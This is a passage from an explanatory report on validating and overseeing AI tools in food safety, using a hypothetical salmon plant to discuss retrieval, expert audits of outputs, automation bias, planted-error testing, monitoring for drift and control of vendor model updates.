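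The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 52.15% to 65.57% on 488 questions, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. It also warns that the developers knew what kinds of questions the benchmark contained and could choose documents to suit them. A supplier that demonstrates a retrieval system with its own questions has the same advantage.

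A plant can fairly test whether documents improve a model's answers by writing questions with known answers and asking the same model with and without the documents. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) used this paired design for questions about a cancer guideline. Someone who won't choose the documents should write the questions.

Several problems remain even with retrieval. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* cites a review of 30 healthcare studies that found persistent problems with irrelevant passages, unfamiliar subject matter, slow responses and limited explainability. In the salmon plant, a search for "smoking temperature" could return guidance on hot-smoked fish, which reaches temperatures that kill *Listeria*. The model might quote that guidance accurately but wrongly apply it to cold-smoked fish. An outdated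 regulation in the document set could cause a similar error, so someone has to be responsible for keeping the set up to date.

Retrieval also depends on the question. If staff ask only about *Listeria*, the search may miss the pages on botulism. To find omissions, the plant can go through the relevant regulation or hazard guide one requirement at a time and ask the model which passage of the plan meets each one. The topics checked then come from the regulation or guide rather than from the model. The model may still cite a vague sentence as meeting a requirement, so a trained person has to read each cited passage, starting with those for the requirements that protect against the most serious harm.

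## Using domain experts to audit outputs

A trained person has to read the passages a language model cites, and most other safeguards also end with someone looking at an output. How much this protects consumers depends on what that person can notice and whether they keep looking for errors after seeing the model's answer. A company can measure both by auditing its reviewers as well as its outputs.

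### What experts can and cannot judge

An expert can recognise an output that conflicts with established science. ComBase's users, for example, noticed that its old model predicted that carbon dioxide would speed up bacterial growth. Bahroun and Abdeljaouad give the example of a language model that suggests a substitute ingredient for an energy bar. The recipe may read well, but a food scientist would think to check whether the substitute introduces an allergen or raises the water activity enough for bacteria to grow.

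Experts also know facts that the model was never given. One manager interviewed for *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier around the season and may fall behind on hygiene. In the salmon plant, a cleaner may know that a drain backed up on Tuesday night, an event that no sensor records.

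An expert cannot check a predicted probability by inspecting the product. Salmon with *Listeria* looks and smells normal, so if the model gives a lot a 2% probability of contamination and the right figure is 3%, examining the lot will not reveal the error. Finding it requires comparing the model's probabilities with laboratory results, as in a reliability diagram.

Experts can also mistake a familiar line of reasoning for a correct one. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj et al., 2025) reports interviews with psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out a model that predicts which treatment a patient needs. The psychologists trusted it more because it listed the evidence for and against each prediction, much as they would. The study used synthetic patient records and focused on trust, so it doesn't show whether the psychologists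 trusted the model more when it was right.

Food researchers have rarely asked experts to assess AI outputs about safety. Bahroun and Abdeljaouad reviewed 41 studies of generative and foundation models. Of the 31 that dealt with food safety, authenticity or quality, only one reported a human or expert assessment.

### Accepting wrong outputs

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A manager makes an error of commission by releasing a batch because the model rated it safe, even though the temperature log shows that the cold store failed. A reviewer makes an error of omission by approving a drafted plan without noticing that it leaves out botulism.

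Trained experts can still be misled by an AI's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A plant therefore risks approving batches it should reject if its software requires one click to approve a batch but a written form to reject one.

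A company can measure automation bias by recording each reviewer's judgement before and after they see the AI's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, explains that the cases to count are those in which a wrong output changed a correct first judgement.

Say a manager at the salmon plant reviews 200 lots, and the model is wrong about 20 of them. Her first judgement is right for 15 of those 20, but she changes six of the 15 to match the model, so her rate of automation bias is 40%. Her first judgement is wrong for 30 of the other 180 lots, and the model leads her to correct 24 of these mistakes. Overall, she makes 18 more correct decisions with the model than without it.

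The plant could still be worse off. If the six lots are contaminated and she now releases them, they cost $1.17 million at the earlier figure of $195,000 each. The 24 corrections save $120,000 if they only prevent needless holds.

It is less clear what makes the bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports inconsistent findings on time pressure, for instance. It also cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a diagnosis when the software disagreed with them.

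### Ignoring good advice

People can also rely on a model too little. The best evidence of this in food safety comes from a large American city whose inspections department tested two algorithms in February and March 2016. Glaeser and colleagues advised on the test's design and analysed the results.

Inspectors first listed the restaurants they planned to visit, in order. The city's data team then added restaurants ranked highly by either algorithm, shuffled the list and asked the inspectors to work down it. One algorithm used each restaurant's average number of past violations. The other was a random forest that also used reviews and other data from Yelp. The inspectors knew that the data team had added restaurants, but the department didn't tell them that an algorithm had chosen the additions.

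The department gives each violation 1, 2 or 5 points according to its severity. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 points. Those picked by the algorithms averaged about five points more, the equivalent of one more serious violation, such as insufficient refrigeration. The simple average did about as well as the random forest, although the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

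But the inspectors mostly kept to their own choices. They visited 58% of the restaurants only they had ranked in the top 20, compared with 27% and 29% of those only one of the algorithms had. These figures imply about 227 visits in total, enough to cover all 205 of the algorithms' picks. If the inspectors had gone to those first, they would have found roughly 40% more violation points, assuming the restaurants they skipped resembled the ones they visited.

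Inspectors most often said they passed over the algorithms' picks because the algorithms ignored travel distance. But an unvisited restaurant that the algorithms had picked was often closer than the one they went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little evidence that inspectors were choosing restaurants that were more overdue for inspection or had more serious violations. The researchers suspect that inspectors followed rules of thumb, such as going to older businesses.

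The study has some weaknesses. Inspectors completed only 361 of the 1,042 inspections on their lists, and nobody knows how clean the other restaurants were. The city also changed how it compiled the lists halfway through. Past violations may partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was. The numbers come from a preliminary draft, but the published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), reaches much the same conclusion. It adds interviews with 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose.

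### Whether people and AI do better together

Other experiments suggest that the inspectors were not an unusual case. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

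The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

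Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

These studies mostly tested older kinds of AI, and the loss wasn't constant over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35).

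The second of those figures is based on only 171 results because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is some evidence for what they both found.

Average results can't predict what will happen in one plant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In other research it cites, AI help improved some readers' performance and worsened others'. A plant should therefore measure how well its reviewers and the model perform separately and together.

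It should also consider who can overrule whom. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Suppose the salmon model catches 90 of 100 contaminated lots, the food safety manager would catch 60 on her own, and their mistakes are independent. She will then doubt 36 of the model's 90 correct warnings. If she has the final say and releases half of those 36, but holds six of the ten lots the model missed, the plant catches 78 lots, which is more than the manager would catch alone but fewer than the model would.

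If the model and the manager can each hold a lot, and neither can release a lot the other has held, the plant catches 96, but it also holds more clean lots. If the model wrongly holds 10% of clean lots and the manager 5%, together they hold 14.5%. The salmon plant's statement of use already works roughly this way.

### Choosing reviewers and outputs

Auditing outputs starts with choosing people who can recognise the errors that matter. A microbiologist can check a predicted growth rate but may not know that the slicing line has no metal detector. Bahroun and Abdeljaouad assign experts to look for chemical or operational implausibility, laboratory staff to confirm analytical thresholds, and trained tasting panels to judge flavour. A drafted HACCP plan probably needs at least two readers, one trained in hazard analysis and one who works on the line.

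Reviewers also need to know that they are allowed to reject an output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against performance targets that penalise people for overriding a system. A plant that rates its quality staff by how many lots they clear per shift gives them an incentive to accept the model's outputs.

In the audit, reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. For example, a reviewer would read the temperature log and cleaning record for a lot, write down "hold" or "release" with a reason, and only then open the model's estimate. This takes longer than ordinary review, so a plant may want to do it only for the audited sample.

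The number of outputs an expert reviews per sitting matters too. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, Harvard researchers Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel found that inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day. If the decline is steady, inspectors cite about 15% fewer violations at the sixth inspection than at the first. Reading drafts at a desk may be more or less tiring than inspecting kitchens, but it makes sense to keep sessions short and shuffle the order so that the same kind of output doesn't always come last.

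The plant then has to decide which outputs to check. A purely random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate but spends most of the reviewers' time on harmless outputs. A sample of only the riskiest outputs finds more errors but exaggerates how common they are. The answer is to divide the outputs by risk, pick at random within each group, and check a larger share of the risky group:

| Group | Outputs | Checked | Seriously wrong | Estimated total wrong |
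|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes or relaxes a control | 100 | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| All others | 900 | 60 | 3 | 45 |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 65 |

The error rate is about 6.5%, not the 11% that a simple count of the checked outputs suggests. More than two-thirds of the estimated errors are in the ordinary group, which a plant that checked only risky outputs would never have examined. (With only three errors among 60 outputs, the rate in that group could be anywhere from 1% to 14%.)

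The risky group should include outputs that report no problem, because these are the outputs that can hide a missed hazard, and reviewers naturally check them less closely than alarms.

### Planted errors

The audit in the table assumes that reviewers notice every error in the outputs they review. To find out how many they miss, the plant can have someone insert known mistakes into some of the outputs, then count how many the reviewers catch.

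If 5% of outputs are seriously wrong and reviewers catch 80% of planted errors, the share of outputs that pass review while still wrong is

5% × (1 − 0.80) = 1%

Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, reviewers catch 40, and 10 get through.

In practice, the plant sees only the 40 errors that were caught. It can divide them by the catch rate to estimate the total, 40 / 0.80 = 50, and conclude that about ten remain. This estimate is only as accurate as the catch rate. If the 80% comes from catching 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so between 2 and 31 errors could remain. Planting 100 errors and catching 80 would narrow that range to between about 6 and 16.

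Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Suppose the 20 planted errors are ten wrong numbers and ten missing hazards, and reviewers catch all of the wrong numbers but only six of the missing hazards, for an overall catch rate of 80%. If 40 of the 50 real errors are missing hazards, reviewers working at the same rates will catch 34 and miss 16. The plant should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of error and base the mix of planted errors on mistakes the tool has made.

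Bahroun and Abdeljaouad suggest test cases for language models, including outdated rules, rules from the wrong country, contradictory sources and questions that have no answer. They also recommend testing how people react to confident but wrong explanations, because reviewers are most likely to defer to the model in those cases.

Reviewers should know that the plant inserts deliberate errors, but not where or when. Even so, the catch rate may overstate how well they catch real errors, because people who expect a deliberate error in every tenth document will probably read more carefully than people who have seen 200 good ones in a row. Keeping deliberate errors rare helps, but it then takes longer to collect enough of them to estimate the catch rate.

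Planted errors must never reach the factory floor. One person should keep a list of them, and the software should block any altered document from use until that person has restored the original.

### What two reviewers both miss

Two people who review the same document independently can estimate how many errors remain without planting any, using the earlier method for comparing two hazard lists. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14 different errors, so an estimated one remains.

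Small changes in the overlap can change the estimate substantially. If only 6 errors were shared, the estimate would be 20 errors, with 4 still to find. The result is therefore only a rough guide to whether another review is worthwhile.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose a plan contains ten obvious errors and ten obscure ones, and each of two reviewers has a 95% chance of noticing each obvious error and a 20% chance of noticing each obscure one. On average, each reviewer finds 11.5 errors, including 9.4 that both find, so the estimated total is 14. The reviewers will believe they have found nearly everything, although about six obscure errors remain.

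Using reviewers with different backgrounds reduces this problem but can create the opposite one. If a microbiologist finds only the microbial errors and an engineer only the mechanical ones, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will predict many missed errors that don't exist. The formula works best when both reviewers are competent to check the whole document. The plant can also use specialists, but it should leave their findings out of the calculation.

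### Agreement and overrides

When reviewers disagree about whether an output is wrong, the plant can't treat either opinion as the standard for judging the output. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes three experts at the FDA who judged from written reports whether a drug had caused a patient's illness. Even when researchers reduced the answers to two categories (at least possible, or not), all three experts agreed on only 61% of reports. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. A model that matched one of these experts perfectly would still differ from at least one of the others on 39% of reports.

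Simple percentages overstate agreement when most outputs are fine. Suppose two reviewers read 100 outputs, both accept 85, both reject 5 and disagree about 10, with each of them rejecting 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90%. But each accepts 90 outputs, so they would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

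If two reviewers agree on 90% of outputs and would agree on 82% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A low value may mean that the reviewers need clearer criteria, or that experts can't answer the question without a test. Reviewers who agree closely can still be wrong, since both may have learned the same mistake.

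Outside the audit, staff should record a reason every time they overrule the model, and the plant should compare those reasons with what happened. The inspectors who blamed travel distance show why a stated reason isn't enough. If a plant finds that overrides based on a specific fact ("the chiller failed at 3 a.m.") are right three times in four, but those justified only by "looks fine" are right one time in five, it should send the facts to the model's developers and stop accepting "looks fine" as a reason.

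This comparison needs laboratory results for the overruled lots, including those that staff released.

### Structured expert elicitation

A plant sometimes has to estimate how often a product will be contaminated before any data exist. For example, if it launches a low-salt salmon that lies outside the model's applicability domain, it has to start with someone's opinion. *Expert elicitation* is a formal way to collect such opinions, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, has published guidance on it.

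Bahroun and Abdeljaouad adapt EFSA's principles to AI outputs. Before anyone gives an opinion, the organisation writes down the question, how it will choose the experts, what evidence they will see, how they will express uncertainty and how it will combine their answers. The experts then assess the evidence separately where possible and discuss it afterwards. The organisation records their disagreements instead of reducing them to a consensus.

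In the salmon plant, the question might be: "Of the first 1,000 lots of low-salt salmon, how many will contain *Listeria*?" "Is the new product risky?" would be too vague, because two experts could agree on the answer and mean different things. Each expert gives a best estimate and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true number:

| Expert | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microbiologist | 10 | 5 to 20 |
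| Consultant | 15 | 8 to 40 |
| Sanitation manager | 60 | 30 to 120 |

The average of the best estimates is 28, or 2.8%, above the plant's 2.5% threshold for holding a lot, but the median is 15, or 1.5%, below the threshold. If the plant chose between the two after seeing the answers, it could get whichever decision it preferred, so it has to choose the rule in advance. Another option is to give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers.

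The discussion may be more useful than either number. The sanitation manager might explain that the new product will run on an old, hard-to-clean slicer, which the other two didn't know. They can then revise their estimates, and the plant can swab the slicer. If a serious disagreement remains, Bahroun and Abdeljaouad recommend a confirmatory test or a referral to someone more senior, and the plant should hold the lots in the meantime.

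The 2.8% elicited from experts is still an opinion, and experts' 90% ranges may contain the true value much less than 90% of the time. The plant should replace the estimate with laboratory results as they arrive, and keep the experts' original figures to see whose were close.

### Loss of skill

Experts can audit an output only if they can still do the work themselves. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals must maintain pathologists' ability to read tissue samples even as AI handles more of them, because oversight depends on that ability. Similarly, a HACCP team that has spent three years editing AI drafts and has never written a hazard analysis may lack the skill to audit those drafts.

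The evidence on how quickly people lose such skills is less developed than that on automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on people who used language models for knowledge work. Those who got fluent help felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. Because this finding is about learning something new, it is most relevant to junior staff and doesn't show that experienced people forget what they know. Most experiments on human-AI teams can't show whether people lose skills either, because they measure performance during the task. Vaccaro and colleagues state in their 2026 analysis that their estimates don't establish the effect on learning or skill retention.

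A plant can track whether its reviewers get worse at finding errors after it adopts an AI tool. Each reviewer should work through a set of cases without help before the plant adopts the tool, and a similar set every year afterward. If a reviewer finds 24 of 30 errors at the start and 18 of 30 a year later, her catch rate has fallen from 80% to 60%, but with only 30 cases that drop could be chance. If a team falls from 80 of 100 to 60 of 100, the plant has good reason to think its reviewers are getting worse, although it should check that the second set wasn't harder.

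The obvious remedy is for the team to work regularly without the language model. They could write one hazard analysis in five from scratch, and new staff could write several before they see a draft from the model. This gives up some of the time the model saves, but it also produces the independent hazard lists that the plant needs for checking drafts.

### Whether a qualified person must decide

Many professionals believe that a qualified person should make every important decision. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* quotes a World Health Organization principle that "the final decision should remain with humans". Food Safety Magazine's *FAO* (2026) reports that Aaron O'Sullivan of Danone expressed a similar view at a December 2025 webinar, where he described how the company uses AI to look for emerging risks. Supporters can point out that experts have knowledge the model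 lacks, and that someone must be accountable for the decision if people fall ill.

Critics reply that a rule requiring human oversight assumes that people can provide it. If they can't, the rule adds a signature without adding protection. It may even make things worse, because a company or regulator may accept a weak model in the belief that a person will catch its mistakes. That person then takes the blame for errors they had little chance of noticing.

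The evidence supports the critics on several points. People do accept wrong outputs, the restaurant inspectors' overrides didn't improve their choices, and giving a person the final say usually lowers performance when the AI is better at the task. A company also can't assume that people will correct the model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study of three difficult tasks with out-of-distribution examples, in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone.

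But the same evidence shows that when people are better than the AI at the task, as in the bird experiment, the two together beat either alone. Review also works better when an output is easy to check. FDA staff were sceptical of software that judged whether a drug had caused an illness, but they accepted software that found duplicate reports, because a person can compare two reports fairly quickly. *Trusting the Tool* similarly notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. Most of the experiments measured average performance on tasks where the person and the AI were answering the same question, so they provide little evidence about how much a cleaner who knows that a drain backed up could help.

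Somebody has to answer for the food whether or not that person improves the model's accuracy, so the argument about responsibility doesn't depend on these results. But a manager can answer for the rule without approving each decision, as with the pasteuriser's valve.

So a company should always name a responsible person, but it should rely on that person's review only as far as it has measured how many errors the review catches. If the salmon plant's reviewers catch 60% of missing hazards, the plant should expect them to miss the other 40%, and it needs a separate hazard list or a laboratory test that doesn't depend on the same reviewers.

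## Watching reliability after adoption

A model's test results show how it performs under the conditions of the test. If the salmon plant validates its model in March, it learns how the model performs with that month's suppliers, sensors and bacteria. By November, a new supplier may be delivering fish with more *Listeria*, a thermometer may read half a degree low, and the software company may have replaced the model. The plant would still have only its March performance figures, which may no longer be accurate.

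People outside the plant probably won't notice the decline. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a device's gradual decline, because that isn't a reportable event. Food companies can't count on complaints either, because so many illnesses go untraced.

### Tracking inputs and outcomes

The plant can detect problems earliest from the model's inputs, because they are available immediately, while culture results take days. Each week the plant can compare its sensor readings with those from the validation period, and count missing readings, out-of-distribution cases and lots above the threshold. If the model usually flags 10% of lots and one week flags 2%, something has probably changed, even if no laboratory result shows it yet.

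Bittsánszky and colleagues list lighting, camera placement, the type of contamination, processing speed and differences between species as strong influences on how well cameras perform in slaughterhouses. A plant should log changes in these conditions next to the model's outputs, so that if alerts stop, staff can check whether, for example, someone moved a lamp that day.

A new strain may behave differently even when the inputs look normal, so the plant also has to compare the software's stated probabilities with laboratory results. It should keep a fixed test set of stored sensor records with known results and rerun it after every software change. Because the records stay the same, any difference in the outputs must come from the software. Old records can't represent a new product, so *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, also recommends testing each update on a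 fresh set of shifted cases, meaning cases that differ from the earlier data.

### Setting the alarm in advance

Say several plants share the salmon model, and last month it gave 400 lots a 5% probability of contamination. The plants held and cultured all 400, because 5% is above the 2.5% threshold. If the estimates are right, about 400 × 0.05 = 20 lots should test positive. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance, is

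√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 4.4

If 32 lots test positive, that is 12 more than the expected 20, or about 2.75 standard deviations. If the model were correct, 32 or more lots would test positive only about 0.7% of the time, so the plants should investigate.

When lots have different probabilities, the number of standard deviations is

z = (positives − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

In the earlier silent trial of 1,000 lots, the model predicted 51 positives and the laboratory found 80. The standard deviation is 6.4, so the gap of 29 is about 4.5 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

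A more sensitive alarm produces more false alarms. With an alarm at 29 positives, about two standard deviations above the expected number, the plants would have a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of monthly checks. At 32 the chance is 8%, but a small change can go unnoticed for longer. If the true rate rises to 6.5%, the plants will find about 26 positives a month, and in most months the alarm won't go off. After four such months they will have about 104 positives against an expected 80, a difference of 2.75 standard deviations, the same as for 32 positives in one month. They should therefore watch the running total too.

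The formula treats lots as independent, but one dirty slicer can contaminate ten lots in a day. Before concluding that the model is at fault, staff should check whether the laboratory has changed its method, then break the positives down by plant, product, supplier and date. They should investigate a count of 8 as carefully as a count of 32, because a low count may mean the laboratory is missing contamination.

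The plants should also decide in advance what happens after an alarm, since a production manager with a full cold store has every reason to call it bad luck. Bittsánszky and colleagues expect a mature digital HACCP system to make clear which signal triggers an alert, who approves the response, and how staff document and verify the correction. The salmon plants' rule could be:

The food safety manager investigates at 2.75 standard deviations, and the plants hold and culture every lot while she does. The plants stop using the model at 4 standard deviations, or if she has not explained the alarm within a week.

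### Outcomes seen only for flagged cases

The 400 lots were an easy case because the plants tested all of them. Most lots below the threshold, however, leave the plant untested, so fail-dangerous errors among them go unnoticed. Suppose the model flags 100 of one plant's 1,000 lots in a year, and cultures find *Listeria* in 30 of them. If the plant tests nothing else, it will never record a miss, and the model will seem to catch every contaminated lot.

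The plant can correct for this by testing a random share of the unflagged lots. If it cultures 90 of the 900 and finds two positives, those two represent about 20 contaminated lots, because it tested one in ten. The model has then caught roughly 30 of 50 contaminated lots, or 60%. Counting only the known positives would wrongly give 30 of 32, or 94%.

The estimate is still rough, because two positives out of 90 could come from anywhere from about 2 to 70 contaminated lots among the 900. Testing more lots or pooling results with other plants would narrow the range. Software should choose the lots, since staff may pick convenient or suspicious ones. The plant should hold each chosen lot until its result arrives.

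Acting on a flag can also change the outcome. The system in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (Bhat, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) used past inspections and new customer reviews to rank restaurants in Santa Clara County, California. It flagged seven of eight restaurants that the county later closed for vermin, on average 117 days before closure, while ranking by inspection history alone flagged none. It also flagged two of six comparison restaurants, neither of which closed. One of them had a follow-up inspection soon after the worrying reviews, and its score later rose from 84 to 100. The flag may have been wrong, or the restaurant may have cleaned up.

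Eight closures are too few to establish the system's accuracy, especially because the researchers tuned some settings on the same eight. Even 800 closures would not resolve the ambiguity. Bhat and colleagues propose sending inspectors to some flagged restaurants, withholding the other flags, and comparing the findings. A food plant shouldn't release flagged lots as an experiment, but it can take samples before staff clean the line or rework the product.

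### The Chicago inspection model

Chicago has more than 15,000 food establishments and about three dozen inspectors. In 2015 its health department began using a model to help decide which establishments to inspect first. The city had fitted the model to 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. Its 16 inputs included past violations, the time since the last inspection, the weather and nearby burglaries.

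Chicago tested the model on 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014, and 258 of them found a critical violation (an immediate health hazard, most often food at the wrong temperature). Inspectors working in their usual order found 141 of these, or 55%, in the first half of the period. According to the city's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors following the model's order would have found 178, or 69%, in the first half, and would have found violations about seven and a half days sooner on average.

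This gain came from a simulation that reordered past inspections. Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019), in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, report that the gain had a standard deviation of 25 days, and that some restaurants with violations would have been inspected later than they were. The simulation also assumes that a restaurant with a violation in late October would have had the same violation in early September. Kannan and colleagues doubt this, partly because two temperature-related violations were more common in summer.

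Kannan and colleagues also found that the model's most influential input was which group of inspectors had last visited a restaurant. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups, one of which found critical violations in 40.6% of its inspections and another in 2.4%. If two restaurants differed only in which of these two groups had visited last, the model would give one of them about 17 times the odds of a violation. Some inspectors may be stricter, or some may visit worse restaurants, but a restaurant can't choose its inspector, and Kannan and colleagues recommended dropping the input. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) found in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* that the model's dependence on inspectors led to unequal benefits across the city. Changing how the city used the scores to schedule visits gave better results than retraining the model.

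It is unclear whether the model helped. Routine inspections found more critical violations after 2015, as they might if the model worked, but so did inspections prompted by complaints. Kannan and colleagues had expected complaint inspections to find critical violations at the same rate or a lower one if routine visits were catching problems earlier. Stricter inspections or a different mix of restaurants could explain both increases, and city staff told the researchers that changes made after feedback from the state health department might be responsible. The City of Chicago's first-quarter figures also show the rate of critical violations rising before the city began using the model, from 12.7% in 2013 to 15.2% in 2014. Using the old inspection order in some randomly chosen weeks would have given the city a much better comparison.

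By the first quarter of 2018, the rate was 19.4% (468 of 2,413 inspections), compared with 14.1% in the training data. If the model's estimates had still averaged 14.1%, the city would have expected 340, and the alarm formula would give a z of more than 7. The ranking might still have been fine, and the city used the model only to order visits. A bigger problem came in July 2018, when a new food code changed the violation categories the model was trained to predict. Kannan and colleagues suggested matching the old codes to the new ones and keeping the most recent year for validation.

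Chicago did avoid the problem of unseen outcomes. The model changed the order of inspections but not which restaurants were inspected, so the city also got results for low-scoring restaurants. Even so, inspectors might guess that an early visit means a high score and look harder for violations.

### Approving updates in advance

An update can restore a model's performance, but it also creates a model that nobody has tested. Medical device makers can handle this with a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current final guidance for AI-enabled devices, recommends that a plan describe:

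- the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- how it will develop, validate and introduce them
- what effect they are likely to have.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one, if it follows the plan. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that this isn't blanket permission to let a model keep learning by itself, use it for new purposes or replace it with a different model.

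*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The developers also checked that it was no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

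Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. The researchers could not say why more manufacturers don't use them.

Other regulators are adopting the idea. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of device regulators has issued final guidance covering medical software in general. In the EU, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

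No regulator approves the salmon plant's model, but the plant can agree on a similar plan with its supplier. The supplier might retrain the model every quarter on data from new lots, collected with the same sensors. The plant would accept a new version only if it caught at least as many contaminated lots as the old one in both the fixed test set and recent lots. A new product, sensor or use would fall outside the plan and require full validation.

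### When a vendor changes or retires a language model

Most companies use language models that run on the vendor's computers, and the vendor may update them without notice. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model named in a company's compliance documents may not be the one the company is using. The FDA raised the issue in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, though the paper sets no requirements. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates to models they buy, for instance through contracts and technical controls.

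*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes that users write down how the model may behave, group tests by type of risk, and block any update that fails. In exploratory trials on several versions of language models, tests aimed at specific risks found declines that overall scores missed.

A plant could start with 200 saved requests. *RADE* measures the change between two versions as

D = share of requests for which the versions choose a different outcome

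where the outcome might be answering, declining or referring the question to a person. If 12 of the 200 outcomes change, D is 6%, and staff should read those 12. Say nine of them went from "ask the food safety manager" to a direct answer. The new version might then be more dangerous even if its average accuracy has improved.

D can't detect a change in what an answer says. If the old version gave 72°C for 15 seconds as a pasteurisation temperature and time, and the new one gives 62°C for the same 15 seconds, both have answered and D is zero, so staff also need to mark the answers for correctness. The plant should also run the old version twice before comparing it with the new one. If the two runs differ on 5% of requests, a D of 6% is weak evidence that the update changed anything.

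The plant has to set up much of its protection before the vendor makes a change. It can ask for a dated version that stays fixed, notice before that version is retired, and a period when the old and new versions are both available. It should save the old version's answers, because it can't rerun a model that the vendor has switched off. Running a few saved requests every morning may reveal an unannounced update. If the vendor won't offer a fixed version, the plant can limit the tool to work that staff check against a source, or run an openly available model on its own computers.

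When the vendor retires the validated version, the plant should treat the replacement as a new model. If the replacement fails its tests, staff go back to doing the job by hand, which is possible only if they have kept the skill.

### Recalibrate, revalidate or withdraw

| What the plant finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Contamination is more or less common than predicted, but the ranking holds and nothing else has changed | Recalibrate, then check the new probabilities on later lots |
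| A new product, sensor, laboratory method or model version, or a worse ranking | Revalidate before relying on the model again |
| The model fails revalidation, reaches the stopping rule, or has an alarm nobody can explain by the deadline | Withdraw |

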